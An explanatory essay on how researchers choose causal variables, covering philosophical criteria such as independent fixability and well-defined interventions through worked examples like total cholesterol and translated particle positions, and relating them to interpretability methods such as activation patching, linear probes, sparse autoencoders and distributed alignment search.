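# Choosing causal variables, and learning them from the activations of neural networks

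## Causal models, interventions and the variables read from a neural network

A causal model describes a system by a set of variables and how each depends on the others. Researchers have to choose the variables before they can ask what causes what, and most systems allow many choices. An economist can describe a country by its unemployment rate or by the working status of each resident, and both descriptions may be accurate. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial neural networks, face the same choice. They derive candidate variables from the numbers a network computes and then make causal claims about them, such as the claim that a certain pattern of numbers makes a language model refuse a request.

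### Variables, equations and interventions

A variable, in this sense, is a quantity that takes exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive values in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the rest of the apparatus with a gas grill. Four of its variables get their values from outside the model: whether the gas is connected (0 or 1), where the knob stands (0 for off, up to 3 for high), whether someone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. Three more depend on those: the gas level, the flame, and how cooked the meat is (0 for raw, up to 3 for well done). A structural equation puts one effect on the left and its immediate causes on the right:

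- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right-hand side of an equation to the variable on the left. It contains less information than the equations. For example, it has an arrow from the igniter to the flame but doesn't show that the igniter multiplies the gas level. Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables are in the model. If we remove the gas level, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame.

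Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the cook presses the igniter and the meat is on. The equations then give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. An intervention sets a variable from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes and influences the effect only through that variable. To model holding the flame at low, we replace the equation for the flame with Flame = 1. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame changes only the things that the flame affects.

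An intervention must cut the variable off from its usual causes, because otherwise a correlation could be mistaken for an effect. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings on storms, so a low reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x, as opposed to observing that X is x. With X for the reading and Y for the storm, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* states that P(Y | X = x) is not equal to P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) is. The change must also reach the effect only through the variable, so that the variable isn't credited with an effect the intervention had by another route. If an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they recover through a placebo effect, the experimenter's act changed their recovery, but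 not through the drug.

### A trained network as a causal system

A neural network computes its output in stages, or layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers that it computes at a given layer for a given input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the whole computation as a chain:

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad y = a^{(L)}$$

Here x is the input, y the output and L the number of layers. Each step is a structural equation, like those in the grill example. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its results to a running vector, the residual stream, at every token (a word or piece of a word). Many of the methods below read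 that vector.

Few systems are as open to experiment as a neural network. The input and the stored weights fix every activation, and anyone who has the weights has all the equations. By contrast, the grill model assumes there is enough oxygen for a flame, and a physiologist's equations are partly guesswork. Someone with a network's weights can also record every number in a run, overwrite any of them partway through, and run the remaining layers on the result.

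The standard experiment of this kind is activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input and on a "source" input, then repeats the base run while copying in some of the activations from the source run. If the output moves, the copied part made a difference. The replacement can also be an average over many inputs, or zero. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect. For an input x, an output measure m (say, the probability of a certain word) and an internal part z, it is the difference between m when z takes its natural value z₁ and m when the researcher sets z to z₂:

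$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Such experiments need a z, and knowing all the equations does not provide one. The individual coordinates of the activations are micro-variables, fine-grained quantities like the pixels of a photograph. A macro-variable is a coarser function of micro-variables that takes the same value for many micro-states. The grill's flame is a macro-variable, since "Flame = 2" covers many arrangements of burning gas, and the person who wrote the model chose it in advance. A trained network does not come with macro-variables already chosen. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced one kind of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one block of one layer.

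A complete, accurate record of the numbers a network computes during a run would still leave ordinary questions unanswered. Mueller and colleagues give the example of asking whether a model refused a request because of toxicity or because the request mentioned some demographic group. An answer needs variables for those two things and a rule that assigns them values from the activations. Even when the subject matter is familiar, the obvious variables can be wrong. The same survey describes work on a network that plays the board game Othello. One group found that the network's activations represented pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's", rather than as black or white, as an earlier group had supposed. The code for a given piece therefore flipped with every turn.

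A researcher cannot test every candidate variable, because a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ sets of neurons and its activation space has infinitely many directions. Philosophers have proposed criteria for judging candidates, while interpretability researchers have mostly developed methods for finding them.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest candidate is a single neuron, one coordinate of an activation vector, which is a micro-variable that the researcher uses unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the ideal case: a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Researchers have found neurons in an image-generating network that produce trees or windows, and confirmed their role by switching them on and off. Most neurons are less specific. A polysemantic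 neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, for example capitalised words, animal names and single digits.

One proposed explanation for this is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so any further features must have directions that overlap with others. A plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network that stores five features in it has to spread their directions around the plane. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports such arrangements, including pentagons, in very small trained networks. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, but the interference stays small while few features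 are active at a time. Each neuron then helps represent many features, which would make it polysemantic. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

If the neurons are the wrong axes, a researcher interested in a particular property can look for a better one by training a linear probe. She collects activations h from many inputs, labels each input for the property, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and w·h + b is the value of the proposed variable. The labels can also be numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on sums such as "8+5=" to recover the sine and cosine of the total for waves of various periods. An accurate probe shows that the property can be read from the activation, much as the weather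 can be read from a barometer. Joshi and colleagues separate this from the question of how the output would change if someone altered what the probe reads. To test that, Feucht and colleagues took prompts like "What is four months after March?", where the sum is 7, and overwrote the probes' readings with those for another sum. Changing the sum to 6, for example, should change the answer from July to June. With the edited features scaled up by a factor of ten, the answers shifted towards the targets.

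Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a separate model that researchers train to rebuild activations as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here x is the activation and b is a constant vector. Each dᵢ is a dictionary direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is its value for this input, which is never negative and usually zero. The error, ε(x), is the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) omits the error term and writes the sum as an approximation of x. In that paper, M is much larger than the number of coordinates in x. A dictionary direction together with its value is a latent, a term also used in *Features that Make a Difference* (2024).

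The values come from an encoder, which commonly multiplies x − b by a learned matrix, adds another constant vector and replaces negative results with zero. Training reduces the squared length of the error while penalising the sum of the latent values, so that few of them are active at once. Neither quantity measures how the network later uses the activation. In a hypothetical example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an SAE might split the activation at "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" into elements for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

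Distributed alignment search (DAS) begins instead with a hypothesis about which variables the network uses, and looks for a place in the activations where each of them could sit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the idea with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are

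$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The hypothesis is that it holds one internal variable for each input. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ carried the first input, then copying h₁ from the source run should turn the answer to "true". It does not, because the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. But the two neurons are only the two inputs turned through 20 degrees. Turn them back, copy the first of the rotated coordinates from the source, turn the pair forward again, and the sum is 1.88. The answer is now "true", as the hypothesis predicts.

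In a network of realistic size nobody knows the angle in advance, so DAS learns it. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For many pairs of inputs, the procedure rotates the activations, swaps a chosen block of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. It then compares the output with what the hypothesised model predicts for the same swap, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. Feucht and colleagues write the swap as

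$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o)$$

where hₒ is the activation for the original prompt, h_c the one for the other prompt, and the k columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. Everything outside the subspace keeps its original value. The result is an alignment map, a function that pairs the values of a hypothesised variable with parts of the activation space. A rotation is the usual choice, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more generally, with any learnable transformation that has an inverse, and with a leftover subspace for activity that has no bearing on behaviour.

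The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. With one variable for "first pair equal" and another for "second pair equal", DAS reached an accuracy of up to 1.00, while assigning the variables to groups of unrotated neurons gave 0.73 at best. Feucht and colleagues applied the procedure to calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Copying the contents of the subspace for the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Swaps made just before the layer 18 block that does the addition had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time.

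### Two readings of "feature"

Researchers call the products of all these methods features, but they use the word in two senses. A feature can be a property of the input, such as that the prompt names October or that the sentence is in French. It can also be a part of the network, such as a direction, a subspace or a latent. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes "features of the input" represented as directions, which distinguishes the property from the direction that represents it, but researchers often call the direction itself "the feature". Joshi and colleagues use the second sense, calling any subspace a feature and leaving whether it means anything to be settled by further evidence. Barez and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They reserve "concept" for the unit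 of information.

The swap in the calendar experiment changes the state of the subspace but not the property of the input, since the prompt still asks about April. The answer matches the subspace's new state. Intervening on the property would mean rewriting the prompt, which changes every activation that depends on the month, whereas intervening on the subspace overwrites k coordinates and leaves the text unchanged. Properties of the input also have logical relations that need not hold between parts of a network. No sentence can mention a dog without mentioning an animal, but if one direction represents "dog" and another represents "animal", a researcher can increase the first and set the second to zero.

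## What makes a variable a good candidate for a cause

A direction in a network's activations may not belong in a causal claim even if we can intervene on it. Any formula that turns a network's activations or a patient's blood test results into a number defines a variable. The philosopher James Woodward starts by assuming that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, that is, for working out what would happen under interventions.

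The choice of variables can change what counts as a cause. Suppose a switch sends a train down either the left-hand or the right-hand track, and both lead to the station. The train takes the right-hand track and arrives. If the model has one variable for the position of the switch, the arrival does not depend on it, because the train would have arrived either way. The model could instead have two variables, one for whether the train is on the left-hand track and one for whether it is on the right-hand track (each 0 or 1). In many theories of what caused a particular event, the test is whether the outcome depends on a candidate while the other variables keep their actual values. If we hold "left" at 0 and change "right" from 1 to 0, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so being on the right-hand track now counts as a cause of the arrival.

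### Tests for one variable and tests for several

The main test of a variable on its own is whether anyone can measure it and change it. Woodward suggests in *Downward Causation and Levels* that a variable could pass his other tests and still be so scattered across a system that no ordinary procedure could measure or manipulate it. By contrast, people can change the temperature of a gas by putting it in a heat bath, which changes its molecules in a coordinated way. Woodward admits that he cannot state this condition precisely. There are physical reasons why experimenters can control the pressure of a gas but not an arbitrary function of its molecules, so the condition makes causes depend less on human abilities than it may seem to. A quantity that people can control has to hold steady over the times and distances at which they work.

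Most of the tests concern relations among variables, so a variable can be a good choice alongside some variables and a bad one alongside others. Causes and effects should be logically and conceptually distinct. Setting a cause to a given value should have an unambiguous effect. The relation should also be stable, meaning it still holds when background conditions change. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) discusses biodiversity, which tends to go with stability in ecosystems. Two equally diverse habitats can differ in how their species interact, and therefore in how stable they are, so adding species to an ecosystem may fail to stabilize it. Among ecosystems with similar interactions, though, diversity may be a good cause. Dong thinks nearly all high-level variables depend on context to some extent, so this test is a matter of degree.

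Finally, good variables allow a sparse graph, one with few arrows. The missing arrows make a causal graph informative, because a graph with every possible arrow rules nothing out. Five variables, for example, can be put in 120 orders. For each order, a graph with every arrow from earlier to later variables can reproduce any pattern of correlations, so the data cannot single out one of the 120.

### Independent fixability

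The usual definition of a cause gives wrong answers unless something restricts the choice of variables. Baetu's *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* quotes a version from Woodward's earlier work: X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities while every other variable in the set stays fixed. Let X be whether a person says "hello" loudly, and Y whether she says "hello" at all. Getting a silent person to say "hello" loudly changes both variables, so the definition wrongly counts saying it loudly as a cause of saying it.

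Logical relations between variables can also hide real causes. Blood carries two main kinds of cholesterol: low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. Suppose a model contains LDL, HDL, their total and heart disease. To test whether LDL directly causes heart disease, we have to change LDL while holding HDL and the total fixed. This is impossible because the total is the sum of LDL and HDL, so LDL doesn't count as a direct cause, however harmful it is. If we remove the total from the model, LDL counts as a cause again.

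The philosopher David Lewis required causes and effects not to overlap and not to imply one another. Woodward considers overlap and implication poor guides and proposes independent fixability instead. A set of variables satisfies it if and only if, for each value that each variable can take individually, an intervention could set the variable to that value while separate interventions set every other variable to any of its own possible values. If Rᵢ is the set of values that variable i can take, every combination in

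$$R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n$$

has to be available.

A combination of values is "available" if the logical, mathematical and semantic relations among the variables allow it, along with certain structural facts about the space of states, whether or not it is causally possible. In mechanics, a particle's position and momentum meet this condition, although momentum is mass times the rate of change of position. The greeting variables fail because no one can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". The two track variables also fail because one train cannot be on both tracks, which is a reason to prefer the single variable for the switch. Woodward acknowledges that the condition relies on a prior understanding of what is possible and does not explain that understanding. A statistical substitute is to look for variables whose random disturbances are independent of one another, as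 if each variable had been intervened on separately.

Independent fixability allows some causal claims that a ban on overlap might exclude. In Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, the voltage across a neuron's membrane affects how well certain channels conduct, and the channels are part of the membrane. Some philosophers object that a whole cannot act on its own parts. But the experimenters used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at chosen values regardless of the channels' state. Molecular interventions can also change the channels' conductances while the clamp holds the voltage fixed. Because the voltage and the conductances can be set independently, Woodward counts them as distinct enough for one to cause the other.

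A harder case is a high-level variable in the same model as the variables that make it up. For example, total cholesterol can't change unless HDL or LDL changes, and each of these affects the heart itself. If an intervention may affect the outcome only through the variable it targets, then nobody can intervene on total cholesterol. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner raised this problem for any variable whose value depends on lower-level facts. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what a researcher should hold fixed. He argued that researchers who control for other causes need not control for the lower-level variables that determine the candidate's value.

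Baetu objects that this exemption weakens causal tests. If an experiment changes two variables at once, either could explain the result, and declaring that one of them doesn't count as a rival doesn't rule it out. He thinks ordinary biomedical experiments avoid part of the problem because they compare two similar groups side by side and so don't need to fix every background variable. The remaining problem is uncertainty about what the intervention physically changed, which only more information about the world can remove. The objection is strong for cholesterol. If researchers attributed the effect of lowering LDL to the drop in total cholesterol, they would mislead a doctor who then lowered the total by lowering HDL. The exemption is safe only if the components make no difference beyond their effect on the total.

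### The total cholesterol example

Spirtes and Scheines work through this problem with invented numbers in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. HDL and LDL are independent, and each is either low or high. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, so the share of people with each combination is the product of the two separate shares. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are high. The table gives the probability of heart disease for each combination in two versions of the example.

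| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Heart disease, version 1 | Heart disease, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Take version 1. A researcher who measures only the total will find heart disease in 40% of people with a low total and 30% of those with a high one. For people with a medium total, she will find

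$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{medium}) = \frac{0.32 \times 0.8 + 0.12 \times 0.1}{0.32 + 0.12} \approx 0.61$$

This figure describes the population correctly, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a doctor set someone's total cholesterol to medium. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if the treatment makes HDL high and LDL low, but 0.8 if it makes HDL low and LDL high. The rate for the whole population is about 0.48, so "set total cholesterol to medium" could be good advice or very bad advice. A manipulation is ambiguous when it sets a variable to a value that can be realised in several ways with different effects.

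Confounding is not the source of the trouble, and randomisation does not remove it. Suppose a trial randomly assigns half its patients to a drug that brings the total to medium by raising HDL and keeping LDL low. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in age, diet and everything else that might matter. It does nothing to vary how the drug produces the medium total, because everyone in the treated group takes the same drug. The trial finds a heart disease rate of 10%. A second trial with the same drug finds 10% again, and the researchers conclude that a medium total protects the heart. With a drug that works through LDL, an equally careful trial would have found 80%. If a treatment reaches the medium total through high HDL in a fraction q of patients and through high LDL in the rest, the trial measures

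$$0.8 - 0.7q$$

and reports it as the effect of total cholesterol. The observed 0.61 is the case where q is about 0.27, the fraction that happens to occur in the untreated population.

Spirtes and Scheines consider several honest ways to describe the effect of a medium total cholesterol level. One can give the full range of possible effects, put probabilities on the underlying states, or say "can't tell". A randomised trial would give only one of the possible numbers, which is misleading without the others. Trials with different drugs might well give conflicting results, though, and this could lead someone to suspect the variable. Dong imagines researchers in the 1950s who did not know that cholesterol had components. They could reasonably have guessed from contradictory studies that the total was a mixture.

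Other measurements can also reveal that total cholesterol is a poor choice of variable. The example includes a Disease 1 that depends only on HDL and has no effect on the heart. It occurs in 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL. Among people with a medium total, heart disease occurs in about 36% of those with Disease 1 and 77% of those without it, because Disease 1 is a sign that the medium total comes from HDL. A researcher who didn't know about HDL might draw an arrow from Disease 1 to heart disease. The same problem arises with Disease 2, which depends only on LDL. The correct graph of HDL, LDL and the three diseases connects four of the ten pairs of variables. If we replace HDL and LDL with the total, the graph becomes much denser, because five of the six pairs stay correlated whichever of the other variables we hold constant.

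Version 2 has the same diagram but different probabilities. Both ways of having a medium total now give a heart disease rate of 0.3. The rate therefore no longer depends on how a drug brings the total to medium, and the observed rate equals the rate under intervention. Disease 1 also stops predicting heart disease among people with the same total. Total cholesterol now has a determinate effect on heart disease, but still not on Disease 1, whose probability at a medium total is 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the HDL level.

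These determinate effects are a problem for methods that infer causal graphs from correlations. Such methods normally assume that any independence in the data comes from a missing arrow. In version 2 the independence comes from two probabilities being equal, a coincidence that the usual assumption rules out. Spirtes and Scheines therefore modify the assumption to allow it. They also show that a method that takes every manipulation to be unambiguous would conclude, given data from either version, that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1, although a drug that raised the total through HDL would make the disease much more common. A method that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell" for this effect, but in version 2 it can still recover the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines left open whether a practical method could be both correct and informative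 in general.

The same problem can arise whenever researchers sum or average quantities. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) give the examples of gross domestic product and total imports, whose components may have varied causal roles that are hard to see. Aggregation can also work well, as it does for temperature. The molecules of a gas have an enormous number of possible arrangements at any given temperature, but to a first approximation the arrangement makes no further difference to the pressure. Woodward requires this of any high-level cause, meaning that all, or almost all, of the ways of realising a value should have the same effect, or give the same probabilities for it.

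### Well-defined interventions

Dong sets two conditions for calling an intervention on X well-defined, given an interest in its effect on Y:

- The effect of X on Y is sufficiently determinate under ideal interventions that we can conceive of, whether or not anyone could carry them out.
- With the resources available, researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they have, directly or indirectly, and in a reasonably unambiguous way.

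An intervention can meet the first condition without being feasible. Nobody can double the distance to the moon, but Newtonian mechanics implies a definite effect on the tides. Total cholesterol fails the first condition for heart disease in version 1, and a better experiment would not change that. Dong points out that holding LDL fixed while changing the total doesn't solve the problem, because that is an intervention on HDL, which is a different variable. He would accept the coarse variable if the variation among realisations is small, since coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases.

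Both conditions mention Y, so a variable is well-defined only relative to a particular outcome. In Version 2, total cholesterol is suitable for studying heart disease but not Disease 1. Whether a variable is well-defined can also depend on whether the researcher is studying its total or direct effect. Dong supposes, for the sake of argument, that sex has a determinate total effect on people's choice of college major. A researcher may still be unable to identify its direct effect with social bias held fixed, because all available data come from societies where the bias is always present.

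The statistician Paul Holland held the stricter view that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment, such as drugs, diets or schooling, can be causes. He excluded attributes such as obesity or race, because changing them means changing other features of the person too. This rule removes much ambiguity, since a treatment usually comes with instructions for carrying it out. But it also excludes mass, chemical composition and many physiological states, which scientists routinely treat as causes. Dong considers the rule too restrictive, because many of these attributes have determinate effects that scientists know how to measure.

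Obesity has been the main test case. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that its effect on mortality is undefined because the result depends on how people lose weight. Exercise and dieting might produce the same weight but different death rates. They said that researchers who want to guide policy may do better to study lifestyle behaviours that people can change. Pearl (2018) replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that P(mortality | do(obesity = x)) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets obesity to x, so it does not depend on a choice of method.

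Dong thinks this debate fails to separate two possible reasons for inconsistent results. The first is that exercise may have a side effect, benefiting the heart directly as well as reducing weight. Obesity itself could then still have a consistent effect on mortality. Suppose exercise prevented 5 deaths per thousand among people who lost weight, and other evidence showed that 2 of those 5 would have been prevented without any weight loss. If the two effects add, researchers could attribute the other 3 to the change in weight. The second is that different kinds of excess fat might harm people in different ways, so that "obese" groups together states with different effects. Subtracting a side effect would not solve that problem. Deciding between these possibilities requires physiological evidence, and Hernán and Taubman's argument does not show that the effect of obesity itself is inconsistent.

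Pearl's minimal intervention deals with side effects, but it does not make total cholesterol a good candidate for a cause. For a patient with low HDL and low LDL, raising either one gives a medium total, and neither change is more minimal than the other. In his discussion of obesity, Pearl assumes that researchers can model the joint effect of all the factors that define it, but someone who knows only total cholesterol has no such model.

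Ambiguity can also come from a disputed concept. If some people reasonably take a variable to consist of A, B and C, and others reasonably take it to consist of only A and B, they will disagree about what an intervention on it would change. If C affects the outcome, they will also disagree about the intervention's effect. Dong argues that race is disputed in this way, since people disagree about how much it is a matter of biology, upbringing or ancestry, and more data would not settle the disagreement. He thinks researchers should by default avoid using race as a cause. They could stipulate a simpler definition, but the resulting variable may no longer be the one they wanted to study.

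### Setting the reading of a probe

Total cholesterol has the same mathematical form as a linear probe's reading, w·h + b: it is what we get if h lists the two cholesterol levels, w is (1, 1) and b is 0. The question about the medium total therefore applies to any researcher who wants to set a concept in a network to some value c. In a layer with n coordinates, the activations that give this reading are

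$$\{\,h : w \cdot h + b = c\,\}$$

This is a hyperplane, a flat region with n − 1 dimensions. In a layer with 4,000 coordinates, fixing the reading leaves 3,999 dimensions open. Starting from any activation h, a researcher can reach the hyperplane by moving along any direction v that is not perpendicular to w:

$$h' = h + \frac{c - (w \cdot h + b)}{w \cdot v}\, v$$

Every choice of v gives the same reading, but different choices generally pass different activations to the later layers. By Woodward's standard, "set the concept to c" describes a single cause only if all or nearly all of these activations have the same effect. For an output m, this means that m depends on the activation h only through the reading, so m(h) = g(w·h + b) for some function g.

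Geiger and colleagues' two-neuron network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. A probe that reads h₁ + h₂ has an unambiguous effect on the answer, because any two activations with the same reading get the same answer. A probe for the first input, which reads 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, has an ambiguous effect. The activations (0.94, 0.34) and (0.60, 1.28) both give a reading of 1, to two decimal places, but their sums are 1.28 and 1.88, so the network answers "false" for the first and "true" for the second.

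In this network, the effect of the first reading depends on the second input, just as the effect of a grill's gas depends on the igniter. The second input is also a variable that a researcher can set independently, and it accounts for everything the first reading leaves open. Once she specifies its value, the effect of the first is determinate. A probe in a large language model, however, specifies one dimension and leaves thousands unspecified, and later layers may respond to some of them.

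A probe's high accuracy does not establish that its reading is a good candidate for a cause. Researchers measure accuracy on activations from the network's normal use, where the reading occurs with a particular mixture of values in the other dimensions, and an intervention may produce a different mixture. Similarly, the finding that 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease is correct for the people observed, but it may not hold after an intervention.

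It helps to specify the edit. The usual choice is v = w, which gives the shortest move to the hyperplane and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. "Add this multiple of w" is then a treatment in Holland's sense, and anyone with the weights can repeat it exactly. But the result describes the effect of that edit, much as the 10% in the cholesterol trial described the effect of one drug. The shortest move also depends on the scale used for each neuron, so choosing it isn't neutral. When Feucht and colleagues overwrote probe readings, each edit produced one activation for each prompt. The edits worked, but other activations with the same readings might have had different effects.

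A better test is to keep the reading the same and vary the rest of the activation. Swapping the contents of a subspace between prompts partly does this, because it combines the value from one prompt with the remaining dimensions from another. Feucht and colleagues' swaps of the starting month nearly always had the predicted effect on the model's answer, so for those prompts the rest of the activation seldom interfered with that effect. Other outputs, such as the model's confidence in its answer, could still depend on the rest of the activation.

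## Equivalent descriptions of one system in different variables

Replacing HDL and LDL cholesterol with their total loses information, because the two values can't be recovered from their sum. Other changes of variable lose nothing. Anyone who knows a person's height plus weight and height minus weight can work out both measurements, so the two pairs of variables contain the same information. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes asks how such a translation affects causal claims. Converting inches to feet does no harm, but mixing variables together can, and it isn't always obvious which set of variables is the mixture. For example, psychologists may not know whether extraversion is a basic trait or a blend of several.

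### Two particles described in two ways

Spirtes imagines a population of pairs of particles on a line. The positions P₁ and P₂ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A particle stays where it is unless something outside the system moves it, and moving one has no effect on the other. The causal graph therefore has no arrow between P₁ and P₂. Spirtes then describes each pair by two new variables:

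$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2$$

The translation also works backwards:

$$P_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2C - D), \qquad P_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2D - C)$$

Since the particles don't move, C and D keep their values too. Changing C while leaving D alone has no later effect on D, so there is no arrow between C and D either.

The two descriptions disagree about which actions change a single variable. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the particle at 2 to 0, without touching the other, gives C = 3 and D = 6. This is an intervention on P₁ alone, but it changes both C and D. The reverse also holds. If C = 1 and D = 3, the particles are at −1/3 and 5/3. Setting C to 0 while D stays at 3 puts them at −1 and 2, so an intervention on C alone moves both particles. (Spirtes's paper has the correct end positions but misstates the starting ones as −5/3 and 13/3.)

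C and D are also correlated across the population. Each has a variance of 5, and their covariance is

$$2\,\mathrm{var}(P_1) + 2\,\mathrm{var}(P_2) + 5\,\mathrm{cov}(P_1, P_2) = 4$$

which makes the correlation 0.8. Yet neither causes the other, and Spirtes argues that they have no hidden common cause. The positions can't play that role, because they are the same state at the same moment in different terms. Looking further back does not help, since the correlation is there from the start.

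This breaks the causal Markov assumption, which many methods of causal inference rely on. In its weak form, the assumption is that causally unconnected variables are independent if the set of variables is causally sufficient, meaning that it includes every direct cause shared by any two of its variables. C and D violate this assumption, although P₁ and P₂ satisfy it.

C and D satisfy independent fixability, although they may seem logically related. Every pair of values for C and D corresponds to exactly one pair of positions, so every combination is possible. Only a set that mixes variables from the two descriptions, such as P₁, P₂ and C, fails the test.

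Translation can also turn an arrow into a loop. Suppose A causes B, with A = e_A and B = 3A + e_B, where e_A and e_B are independent noise terms. If C and D now stand for 2A + B and A + 2B, Spirtes's translated equations, once the system has settled, are

$$C = D - e_C, \qquad D = \tfrac{4}{3}\,C + \tfrac{1}{3}\,e_D$$

where e_C = 2e_A + e_B and e_D = e_A + 2e_B. Each variable now depends on the other, and their noise terms are correlated. When Spirtes wrote, there was no provably reliable method for inferring graphs with both loops and correlated noise. He concludes that the "wrong" variables make causal inference much harder, and he keeps the quotation marks around "wrong".

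### Whether interventions can pick out the right set

The result is not peculiar to two particles. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends it to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. (The title alludes to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", an artificial predicate that switches from green things to blue things at some date.) If x is the list of variables, M the matrix of direct effects and e the noise, then any invertible matrix T gives a new list y = Tx with its own equations:

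$$x = Mx + e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y = (TMT^{-1})\,y + Te$$

The new matrix of effects has the same eigenvalues as the old one, so if the original system always settles into an equilibrium, the translated one does too. Eberhardt takes Spirtes's example to suggest that no set of causal variables is uniquely correct. He argues that the problem is quite general, though he leaves open whether it extends to models that draw new noise at every time step.

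Eberhardt then considers how far interventions, or a preference for simpler systems, could help to choose a set of variables. For interventions, he assumes the favourable case in which the system settles after every intervention, because if interventions can't identify the variables there, they can't do so in systems that diverge. Interventions alone are unlikely to help much, because T translates every action on x into an action on y with the same outcome. The two models therefore predict the same result for any action and differ only in whether the action changes one variable or several.

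To break the tie, an experimenter would need to know, before choosing the variables, which actions change just one of them. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how easily this becomes circular. In their imagined dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A's distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts his next attempt because the result matches her prediction, and concludes that she was right. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if actions are interpreted this way, no experiment can refute a model that fits the passive observations.

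A defender of C and D could use Sofia's argument and say that moving one particle, which changes both variables, is an intervention on both. But a defender of P₁ and P₂ can likewise say that changing C alone is an intervention on both P₁ and P₂. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that, in practice, scientists avoid this circular reasoning through protocols, background knowledge and conventions that restrict which actions count as a given intervention.

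Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, make such a restriction explicit. They start from a set of elementary actions and define the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism of only one variable. The positions would be the variables if an apparatus had one knob for each particle, whereas C and D would be the variables if one knob changed only C and another changed only D.

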